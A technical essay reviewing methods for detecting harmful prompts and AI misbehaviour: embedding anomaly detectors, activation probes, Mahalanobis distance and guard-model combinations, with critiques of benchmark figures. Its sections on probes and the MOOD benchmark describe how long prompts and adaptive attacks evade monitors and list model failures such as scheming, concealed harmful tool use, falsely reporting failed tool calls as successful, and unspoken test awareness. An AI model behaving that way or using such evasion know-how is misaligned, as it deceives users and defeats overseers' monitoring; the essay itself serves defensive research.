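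*Trust The Typical*, published in February 2026, handles this problem by using smaller neighbourhoods in more crowded regions. Ganguly and colleagues pass each prompt through three encoders and scale every embedding to length one. For each encoder, they draw a ball around each reference prompt that just reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. These balls are smaller around the tightly packed recipe prompts than around the sparser goat prompts. They also draw a ball around each new prompt that just reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the batch.

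They then compute four features. Two of them are called precision and recall but are different from the error rates of the same names.

| Feature | Ball drawn around | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Each reference prompt | 1 if the new prompt is inside at least one ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Each reference prompt | Number of balls that contain the new prompt, divided by *k* times the number of reference prompts |
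| Recall | The new prompt | Share of reference prompts inside the ball |
| Coverage | The new prompt | 1 if at least one reference prompt is inside the ball, otherwise 0 |

Ganguly and colleagues compute four features with each of three encoders, so each prompt is represented by twelve numbers. They compare one half of the safe reference prompts with the other to find typical values for these numbers, then fit a density model to those values. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. A new prompt gets a high anomaly score if its twelve numbers are unlikely under the model.

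Ganguly and colleagues tested the detector on 18 benchmarks. They report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models and less than 6% extra running time.

### What the benchmark figures measure

Ganguly and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector passes 95% of safe ones. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks and gave a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones and gave 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

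The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts. If so, the detector missed 2.0% of the offensive posts in OffensEval at that rate. Few live services could accept so many false alarms, and the detector would miss more harmful prompts if its threshold were set to raise fewer.

The 40-fold claim also depends on the choice of competitor. The improvement on OffensEval is 37-fold over DuoGuard, a guard model that had 75.2%, but 26-fold over Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter that had 51.7%. On Civil Comments, another toxicity benchmark, Perspective API did slightly better than Trust The Typical (14.1% against 17.2%).

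Results vary widely between kinds of harmful text. The table gives figures for the support-vector version next to the AUROC Ganguly and colleagues found for plain nearest-neighbour distance.

| Harmful data set | Trust The Typical, AUROC | Harmful prompts missed at 5% false positives | Nearest-neighbour distance, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 2.0% | 80.3% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 17.3% | 42.5% |
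| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% | 56.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 68.0% | 37.9% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% |

The best result comes from OffensEval, where all the harmful prompts were social-media posts and all the harmless ones were instructions for chatbots. To separate the effect of source from the effect of harm, the harmless examples would have to include inoffensive posts from the same site.

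The same problem affects the tests on specialised subjects. Trust The Typical had an AUROC above 99% on harmful coding requests, but the safe prompts were again general instructions, so the detector may have been detecting code rather than harm. In the multilingual tests, the harmful prompts came from two benchmarks of harmful text and the safe ones from OpenAssistant, a separate collection. High scores across 14 languages therefore don't show that the detector accepts harmless messages in those languages.

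Differences between sources can be very easy to detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe on a model's early-layer activations, and it separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Two of the tests by Ganguly and colleagues reduce this problem. The first used OR-Bench, which contains both harmful prompts and safe ones that merely sound alarming. With some of the safe prompts as the reference set, the two versions of Trust The Typical missed 22% and 25% of the harmful prompts, while a Llama Guard model missed 15%. The second test used pairs of chatbot responses from one data set, with one response in each pair marked as the one people preferred. No detector did much better than guessing, but the test was very hard because the two responses were often nearly identical and the preferred ones also contained plenty of profanity. Still,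 Trust The Typical's advantage shrinks or disappears when both classes come from one source.

### Why a lone attack may look normal

The features are also a problem because recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts in the batch, and a benchmark supplies many harmful prompts of one kind. For example, if a detector with 1,000 reference prompts and *k* = 5 scores 1,000 offensive posts, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each post is another post close by. The ball centred on the post and reaching that neighbour is small and contains few or no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are very low and the posts look highly anomalous.

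In live traffic, one such post might arrive with 999 ordinary prompts. Its ball must now extend far enough to include five of them. It then also includes about five reference prompts, because those are ordinary too and equally numerous. An ordinary prompt's ball also contains five reference prompts on average. This holds wherever the post lies, as long as the other new prompts come from the same distribution as the reference set. Recall and coverage therefore provide no information about a lone attack, though they could still help against many similar ones.

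Most of the detector's accuracy comes from these two features. Ganguly and colleagues tested reduced versions of it on four harmful data sets. With all four features, the detector missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful prompts. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, it missed between 21% and 35%. The second range is probably a better guide to live performance, though it also comes from tests in which safe and harmful text had different sources.

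The speed figures are more convincing. Ganguly and colleagues built the detector into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and checked each growing response about every 20 tokens. The checks added only 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6.0% for 5,000, because most of them ran while the graphics processor would otherwise have been idle. The language model had only 125 million parameters. A larger one would take longer to write each response, so the same checks would add a smaller percentage. But the detector had only 1,000 reference prompts, and finding neighbours takes more work as the reference set grows.

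### Harmful requests in ordinary language

How well Trust The Typical works depends on how far attacks depart from typical language. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with a large enough reference set, the average of the precision feature falls to 1 − α, where α is the share of harmful prompts that fall where safe prompts never occur. For scrambled text, α may be close to 1. For requests for fraudulent letters, it is close to 0, and the precision feature gives no warning. They also prove that coverage falls on average when safe and harmful prompts occupy the same region in different proportions. However, that result compares two collections of prompts, while a monitor has to judge each prompt individually.

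The nearest-neighbour figures are stronger evidence against the premise. An AUROC of 22% on BeaverTails means that in about 78% of pairs, the harmful prompt lay closer to the reference set than the safe one, and so counted as more typical.

The premise holds up better for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests. A long role-play can consist of ordinary sentences and still be unlike most prompts as a whole, so embedding distance may flag it when perplexity does not. Ganguly and colleagues also tested 46 jailbreaks designed to resemble students' questions and caught 44 at a 5% false-positive rate. The safe prompts again came from a general instruction collection rather than from real students, so the test cannot show whether the detector responded to the jailbreaks' hidden purpose or only to their style.

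Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when safe and harmful text overlap, and suggest combining it with a model that reasons about intent. Embedding distance is more dependable for keeping a narrow service on topic. When the team used mathematics problems as the normal set, nearly all the detectors they tried could separate these problems from questions about cooking or philosophy. Such a service may also need little data. Trust The Typical came close to its full accuracy on most benchmarks with 500 to 1,000 safe examples, which a tutoring company could collect in its first weeks.

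### Adding the response

Even when a harmful prompt looks ordinary, the model's response may show that it is harmful. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) describes a detector that analyses the prompt and response together. It learns from synthetic examples, so developers don't have to collect real ones for each category. It outputs a probability, and developers can adjust the threshold. Tint tested it on three benchmarks, including AdvBench and OR-Bench. The largest improvement over earlier OOD methods was a rise in F1 from 87.1% to 93.4%.

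### Images and text together

If a model accepts pictures as well as text, an attacker can put a harmful request in the picture, where a text filter won't find it. In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such inputs that needs no examples of attacks. They gave a language model a list of harmful-content policies and had it write 40 short concepts for each category, such as "phishing attempts" under privacy. CLIP, an image and text encoder, turns the concepts and each new input into embeddings. The detector measures how strongly the input's picture and text resemble each concept.

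A second network, an autoencoder, is trained only on safe inputs to compress and reconstruct these lists of similarities. It should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. A holiday photograph with a question about the weather might resemble all the concepts weakly. A picture containing a request for a phishing email would resemble a few of them strongly, and because such patterns are rare in the training data, the error would be larger. The detector combines a written description of harmful content with a learned model of normal inputs, so a harmful request can stand out without being unusual in every respect.

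Nian and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5% on three sets of attacks taken together, compared with 85.1% for the next-best method. Their detector was also about 60 times faster than the second-fastest. But they paired every attack set with the same harmless set, MM-Vet, so the detector may partly have learned how MM-Vet's pictures differ from pictures made for attacks. They also report inconsistent AUROCs for what seems to be the same detector on JailBreakV-28K, one of the three sets, with 94.7% in the main comparison and 87.3% in a later table.

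During use, the detector also replaces its least-used concept with whatever part of a new input the stored concepts fail to explain, so that it can recognise new kinds of attack. In the later table, this raised AUROC on all three sets, from 83.8% to 94.5% on one of them. However, nothing checks whether the new input is harmful before it enters the list of unsafe concepts. This may do little damage in a benchmark with many attacks, but nearly all unusual pictures in live traffic are harmless, so the list could gradually fill with concepts from images such as circuit diagrams and holiday photos.

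## Scoring the model's internal activations

A perplexity filter or an embedding detector usually runs a separate small model, but a company can also score the activations of the model it deploys. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers are the activations. A detector can measure how far they are from their usual values, or a probe can learn which patterns in them go with harmful requests.

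### What activations add to the text

The activations for a word depend on the words before it, whereas a keyword filter checks only the word itself. For example, if a user has just described a frozen computer program, the model has to treat "kill" as a routine command to give a sensible answer.

The advantage may be larger for disguised text. A model that correctly answers a question written in a cipher must have decoded it, so the activations probably contain some trace of its plain meaning. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes defended against enciphered requests better than language-model classifiers did.

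Activations can put the evidence in the text into a form that a very small classifier can use, but they cannot add evidence that the text lacks. The model computes them from the text, so a thief and a real customer who send the bank's bot the same message in the same context produce the same activations and remain indistinguishable. For the same reason, the total variation distance between harmful and safe inputs cannot be larger in the activations than in the text.

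### Mahalanobis distance

Some activations vary widely from one harmless prompt to the next, while others hardly change. Ordinary distance ignores this difference. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of a reference set, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new input's list of numbers and μ is the average list in the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together.

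Suppose there are only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently around an average of 0 with variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula becomes √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25).

| Point | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √(9/4) = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(2.25/0.25) = 3 |

The point (0, 1.5) is nearer to the average but more unusual. The second number has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a value of 1.5 is three standard deviations from the average.

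Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used a relative version of this distance, which also takes account of how unusual the input is for text in general:

R(x) = D²(x) − D₀²(x)

D₀ is the Mahalanobis distance from a background set, such as a broad sample of web pages. A positive score suggests the input fits the background better than it fits the reference set. If the background in the example has the same average but a variance of 4 in both dimensions, the point (0, 1.5) scores 9 − 0.56 = 8.44. The point (3, 0) scores 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, because it is no more unusual for the reference set than for text in general.

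However, the relative score can miss an input that is equally far from both averages. The point (8, 0) lies four standard deviations from each and also scores 16 − 16 = 0. A company that uses the relative score might therefore keep the plain distance as a second check.

Both versions need a lot of data. Ren and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers for their translation model, so the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which they estimated from 100,000 examples. With fewer than 513 examples, a developer could not invert the raw matrix.

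### Unfamiliar articles and confident summaries

Ren and colleagues studied harmless inputs that a model handles badly. They trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC News articles with short summaries. When they gave it CNN articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

The detector averages the final-layer activations for all the tokens in the article into one list of numbers, and does the same for the summary. It then compares each list's distance from those of 10,000 training examples with its distance from those of 10,000 web pages.

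They compared this score with perplexity, which here measures how improbable the model's own summary is under that model. A prompt filter computes perplexity on the user's text instead. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of unfamiliar text from BBC articles, with all three scores computed on the summary.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
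| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Forum discussions | 80.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model tended to be more confident about them than about BBC articles. Stock sentences are easy to predict even when they don't summarise the article.

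The relative score helped most when the detector used only the input article, raising the AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail set from 65.1% to 82.8%. The summaries still gave a clearer signal, perhaps because a bad summary looks very different from a good one. But a company that relies on the summaries has to let the model write one before deciding whether to show it.

Ren and colleagues also tested an English–French translation model. Input scores separated medical, religious and software texts and film subtitles from the training data with AUROCs of 84% to 97%, while perplexity's AUROCs were 34% to 66%. Every method failed on legal texts, where the relative input score had an AUROC of only 39%. That failure did no harm, because the model translated legal texts better than any other set, including held-out text of the kind it was trained on. Legal texts also shared the most vocabulary with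 the training data. A text can come from a new source without being difficult for the model, so a developer who cares about output quality has to measure it too.

### Letting the model abstain

Refusing every input that looks unfamiliar would withhold many good summaries, so Ren and colleagues proposed selective generation, in which the system predicts how good each output will be and shows only the better ones. For the rest, it might hide the text or switch off the summary button.

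To test this, they paid people to rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. They then measured how well each score ranked the summaries by quality, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
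|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity partly predicts which BBC summaries are good, but its correlation with summary quality fell to τ = 0.068 on chat dialogues. The distance score hardly distinguishes good BBC summaries from bad ones, but it does identify the sources that the model summarises badly.

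The combined score adds the two percentile ranks. An article in the 90th percentile for distance and the 40th for perplexity scores 130, and one in the 20th for distance and the 95th for perplexity scores 115. If the service withholds summaries that score above 120, it withholds only the first article's. As Ren and colleagues made the system abstain more often, it dropped Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and it kept all the news articles until it was withholding more than 30% of the summaries.

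Half of the texts in this test were Reddit stories or chat dialogues, a far larger share than a news service would normally receive. On BBC articles alone, the combination did no better than perplexity. The distance score is therefore most useful to a service whose users often send it text it was not built for. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work on the type of model behind modern chatbots, but did not test it there. A general assistant also has no single training task to average over, so its developers would have to average over normal traffic instead.

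### From distances to linear probes

If the reference set and the background have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in the relative score cancel. With one number, a variance of 1, and averages of 0 and 2, the score is x² − (x − 2)² = 4x − 4, which is a straight line. A developer can also fit such a line directly:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and applies a threshold. Ren and colleagues trained one to separate BBC articles from web pages. On CNN and Daily Mail inputs, its AUROC was 99.7%, well above that of the relative distance. However, it gave similar scores to unfamiliar news and chat dialogues, so it was less suited to judging how far an input was from the training data.

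To detect misuse, a developer uses supervised learning to train the probe on prompts labeled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the harmful prompts tend to score higher than the harmless ones. An input unlike anything in the training data could fall on either side of the threshold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to avoid the work of collecting labels by selecting individual neurons, single units inside a model, based on which passages activated them and how they affected the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

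### Why probes fail on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. (Anthropic's probes use activations from every layer.) Their 3,175 training examples were nearly all short prompts. They took ordinary harmless prompts from one Google product for training and from another for testing, so the test traffic differed from the training traffic.

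They also built very long test prompts by placing short requests among whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts this long takes a lot of computing, which would be unnecessary if a probe trained on short prompts also worked on long ones.

A probe produces a score for each token, and the developer has to combine these into one score for the prompt. The simplest method is to average them. Suppose harmful tokens score 6, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is 0.

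| Prompt | Average | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, including a harmful passage of 20 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 tokens, including the same passage | −0.99 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 6 | −1.00 | 6 | −0.3 |

Averaging dilutes the harmful passage in the long prompt, much as it hides a short string of gibberish from a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but lets a single odd token cause a false alarm. A rolling average over ten tokens handles all three prompts correctly.

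An attention probe reduces dilution by learning which tokens deserve more weight, but a long enough prompt can still dilute the signal. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, 20 harmful tokens have 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token one.

The results followed the same pattern. The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

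| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Single-token maximum, worst version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe with rolling ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
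| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaged linear probe looked adequate on short prompts but missed nearly every long attack. Versions that took the maximum over single tokens missed few or none, but their false-positive rates on long harmless prompts ranged from 2% to 82%. With these versions, a single token above the threshold raises an alarm, so longer prompts are more likely to cause false positives. If one harmless token in ten million exceeded the threshold, and tokens were independent, nearly 9% of 900,000-token prompts would raise an alarm. The researchers had also set the thresholds on short prompts, where the maximum is usually lower.

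Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further study. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take a maximum.

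The new designs helped mainly with long inputs. On twelve public data sets, where training and test examples came from the same source, an ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. A company whose users send only short messages may not need anything more elaborate.

### Cost and a second opinion

A language-model classifier takes over 10,000 times as much compute to run as the probes. As a rough illustration, suppose each token has 5,000 activations and the classifier has 5 billion parameters. The probes begin with a small network 100 units wide, which needs 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 multiplications per token, while the classifier needs about 5 billion, or 10,000 times as many.

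An attention probe also takes little compute to update as a conversation grows, because it can keep running totals of the weighted scores and the weights instead of reprocessing earlier tokens.

To compare detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted figure. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for Flash-Lite, a smaller model. These figures support the paper's claim that its probes are comparable to the larger language models, but not its occasional description of them as better than language models.

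The probe and the language model can also form a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

To find good thresholds, the researchers first had the language model classify every prompt. They then moved the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts to the probe, at each step choosing the move that added the least error per language model call avoided. Some moves reduced the error because the probe correctly classified prompts that the language model had misclassified.

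The best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases, although the figure in an appendix is about 3%. This combination had a lower error than either detector alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Where the Gemini probes still fail

The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. The probe would therefore raise fewer false alarms than Flash for security professionals, but more for everyone else.

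The probe missed only 2.4% of attacks in a set of known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the averaged linear probe. But it missed 26% of conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. Only 41 of the training examples were of this kind.

The probe missed 42% of attacks adapted to evade detection, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. The probes can therefore catch attacks similar to ones developers already know about with little compute, but a determined attacker can still expect to get past them.

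The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind put into the public versions of Gemini. The study covered only inputs, so it doesn't show how well a probe would recognise a harmful response before the model finishes writing it.

### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for a property that its developers chose in advance, such as whether a request concerns a cyberattack. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a more open-ended method, which describes activations in words. The researchers trained two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

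Anthropic scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, which requires no labelled examples. A vague description leaves out information that the second copy needs to rebuild the activation, so training favours descriptions that convey more. Early descriptions were not insightful, but they became more informative as training continued.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding. In a deployed agent, a description could similarly indicate that the model had detected an instruction hidden in a hotel review, even if its answer did not mention the instruction.

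The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful or easy-to-understand descriptions, so a fluent sentence may include details that the activation does not support. The part that writes the descriptions is also a full language model, so running it on every token would take far more compute than running a probe.

Anthropic nevertheless considers such tools increasingly necessary. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

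Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. As of December 2026, one priority of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

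## Combining anomaly scores with trained safety classifiers

A guard model scores an exchange for signs of harm, while an anomaly detector scores how unfamiliar it is. A company that adds the two scores can catch some failures that its guard model misses, but it will also flag unfamiliar exchanges that are harmless.

Developers usually build a guard model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on examples of safe and unsafe exchanges. They can add a small layer that turns the model's final activations into a single score, or have the model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Feng and colleagues give an example of how either kind can miss a new failure. In their guard's training data, function calls (requests from an AI assistant to another program) always succeeded, and the conversations containing them were labeled "safe". The guard then accepted a conversation in which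 a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked.

### Testing a guard on failures it has not seen

Failures that are new to a published guard model are hard to find because its developers have already trained it on very large safety data sets. If researchers did find some, developers would probably add them to the next version's training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by training their own guards on a narrow data set.

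The researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, and had a language model write responses with different levels of harmful intent. They sorted the conversations into safe and unsafe using another model's scores for the harm in each response. The resulting set of 85,164 conversations left out seven kinds of failure, which the researchers kept for testing.

| Held-out failure | What happens in the conversation |
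|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | An adversarial prompt gets the assistant to help with something harmful |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a tool exists, or that a failed call succeeded |
| Hidden tool use | The assistant takes a harmful action, such as sending private data to a third party, and conceals it |
| Insecure code | The assistant answers a programming question with unsafe code |
| Scheming | The assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and is planning for a harmful long-term outcome |
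| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user and reinforces false or dangerous beliefs |
| Controlling | The assistant tries to direct what the user does |

The first four sets contain unusual prompts, while in the last three the prompts resemble the training data and only the responses are unusual. Jailbreaks are the only adversarial inputs among the seven sets, so they matter most for screening inputs. The other six test whether a monitor can recognise misbehaviour by the model itself.

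The researchers had a language model check samples of the training data for the held-out failures. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. The pretraining data for the guards' base models probably included text about jailbreaks and insecure code, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training.

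### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues tested two of the anomaly scores described earlier. For perplexity, they trained a language model to predict safe conversations, then averaged its surprise over all the tokens in a new one. For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard's own final-layer activations at the last token and measured how far these lay from the activations for safe training conversations. They added the anomaly score to the guard's score with a weight, λ:

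combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

The weight is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances in the study were typically between 50 and 100. The guard outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds that a conversation is unsafe, so 0 means even odds and −4 means a probability of about 2%. The following example uses hypothetical scores and a λ of 0.1.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
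|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request in English | −4 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Familiar kind of unsafe request | 5 | 62 | 11.2 |
| Jailbreak | 0 | 85 | 8.5 |
| Harmless request in Swahili | −4 | 140 | 10.0 |
| Insecure code | −4 | 64 | 2.4 |

With a threshold of 3, the guard alone flags only the familiar unsafe request. With a threshold of 8, the combined score also flags the jailbreak, for which the guard's score was inconclusive, and the harmless Swahili request. It still misses the insecure code, which neither score marks as suspicious.

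The researchers chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false-positive rate. This rule requires no examples of the held-out failures, so the test remains fair. However, it does not account for unfamiliar harmless conversations, because all the conversations used for tuning resemble the training data.

### What the combination catches

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

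| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
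| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but their average includes an eighth set, which contains familiar kinds of unsafe conversations. Every monitor in the table catches about 91% of those. Without that set, both averages are lower, but the gain is similar.

Jailbreak detection improves from under half to 70%, but on insecure code and deception about missing tools, even the combined monitor catches fewer than 1% of cases. Most figures on the public *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* agree with the paper's, but for the guard with Mahalanobis distance on missing tools, it lists 17.4% instead of 2.7%, which would still miss most of these deceptions.

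The gain also depends on the model and the false-positive rate. For the larger Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores raised the average across the eight sets only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that their training settings may not have suited that model. They also report that a small guard with anomaly detection matched or beat a guard 20 times larger without it. This was true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the small combination scored 36.7% and the large guard scored 36.0%. Among the Gemma models, the smallest combination scored 34.8%, while a guard about four times its size scored 38.8%.

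At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.5%, combining all three scores raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At a looser 2%, the guard with Mahalanobis distance reached 56.3%, compared with 44.1% for the guard alone. Anthropic set its classifiers to flag 0.1% of an ordinary chat collection. MOOD cannot test that rate reliably, because 0.1% of its 2,160 familiar harmless conversations is about two. The benchmark therefore does not show whether an anomaly score would help at the low rates a company needs when every flag leads to a refusal.

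Adding more guards did not help. Feng and colleagues trained five and took the highest of their scores, hoping that the guards would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. An extra detector is useful only if it catches things that the others miss, but these guards mostly agreed, and average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%.

### Why tool deception and insecure code get through

In one test conversation, a user asks an assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Few tokens are surprising, since the function call is correctly written and the rest of the conversation is ordinary. The perplexity score averages over the whole conversation, so the few odd tokens have little effect on it. Sycophantic responses are easier to detect because they contain flattering language throughout. A windowed perplexity score might do better on the pizza order, but Feng and colleagues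 did not test one.

Mahalanobis distance fails for a different reason, which is that many of the held-out failures appeared close to the training data. Feng and colleagues found that the guard's activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line, with safe conversations towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. They suggest that the activations had "collapsed" distinctions that the guard did not need for its training task.

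Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance on its activations to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for them overlapped heavily. A guard trained only to separate rude answers from polite ones may likewise represent little about whether a tool call actually succeeded.

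A second problem Li and colleagues describe is that irrelevant variation can hide a useful difference. When they kept only the directions in activation space that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar set, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples from the unfamiliar set to find those directions, and directions that worked for one set worsened detection of others.

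This second problem may explain why activations from a broadly trained model are not necessarily better. Feng and colleagues also measured distances in the original pretrained model, which should preserve more distinctions between inputs than the guard does. Average recall was at most 40.0%, compared with 44.8% when they used the guard's last token. The pretrained activations may contain more information about tools and code, but they also vary for many reasons unrelated to safety.

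At the same threshold, the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 1.8% of the insecure code and 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations, which shows that an anomaly score has little to do with harm.

### The cost to harmless users

Other combinations caused far fewer false alarms on the Swahili conversations. One adds an uncertainty score, obtained by asking a general instruction-following model to rate its confidence that a conversation complied with a set of written rules.

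| Monitor | Average recall, eight sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With uncertainty score | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity provided most of the improvement in recall at about a ninth of the Swahili false-positive rate. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard's perfect result doesn't show that it can distinguish harmful Swahili from harmless Swahili. A guard that understood no Swahili might flag nothing in that language, whether harmful or not.

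Even a small share of unfamiliar traffic can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless conversations are in languages missing from the reference set, and the detector flags them as often as it flagged Swahili. The overall false-positive rate would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the intended rate. With perplexity instead of Mahalanobis distance, the rate would be about 1.2%.

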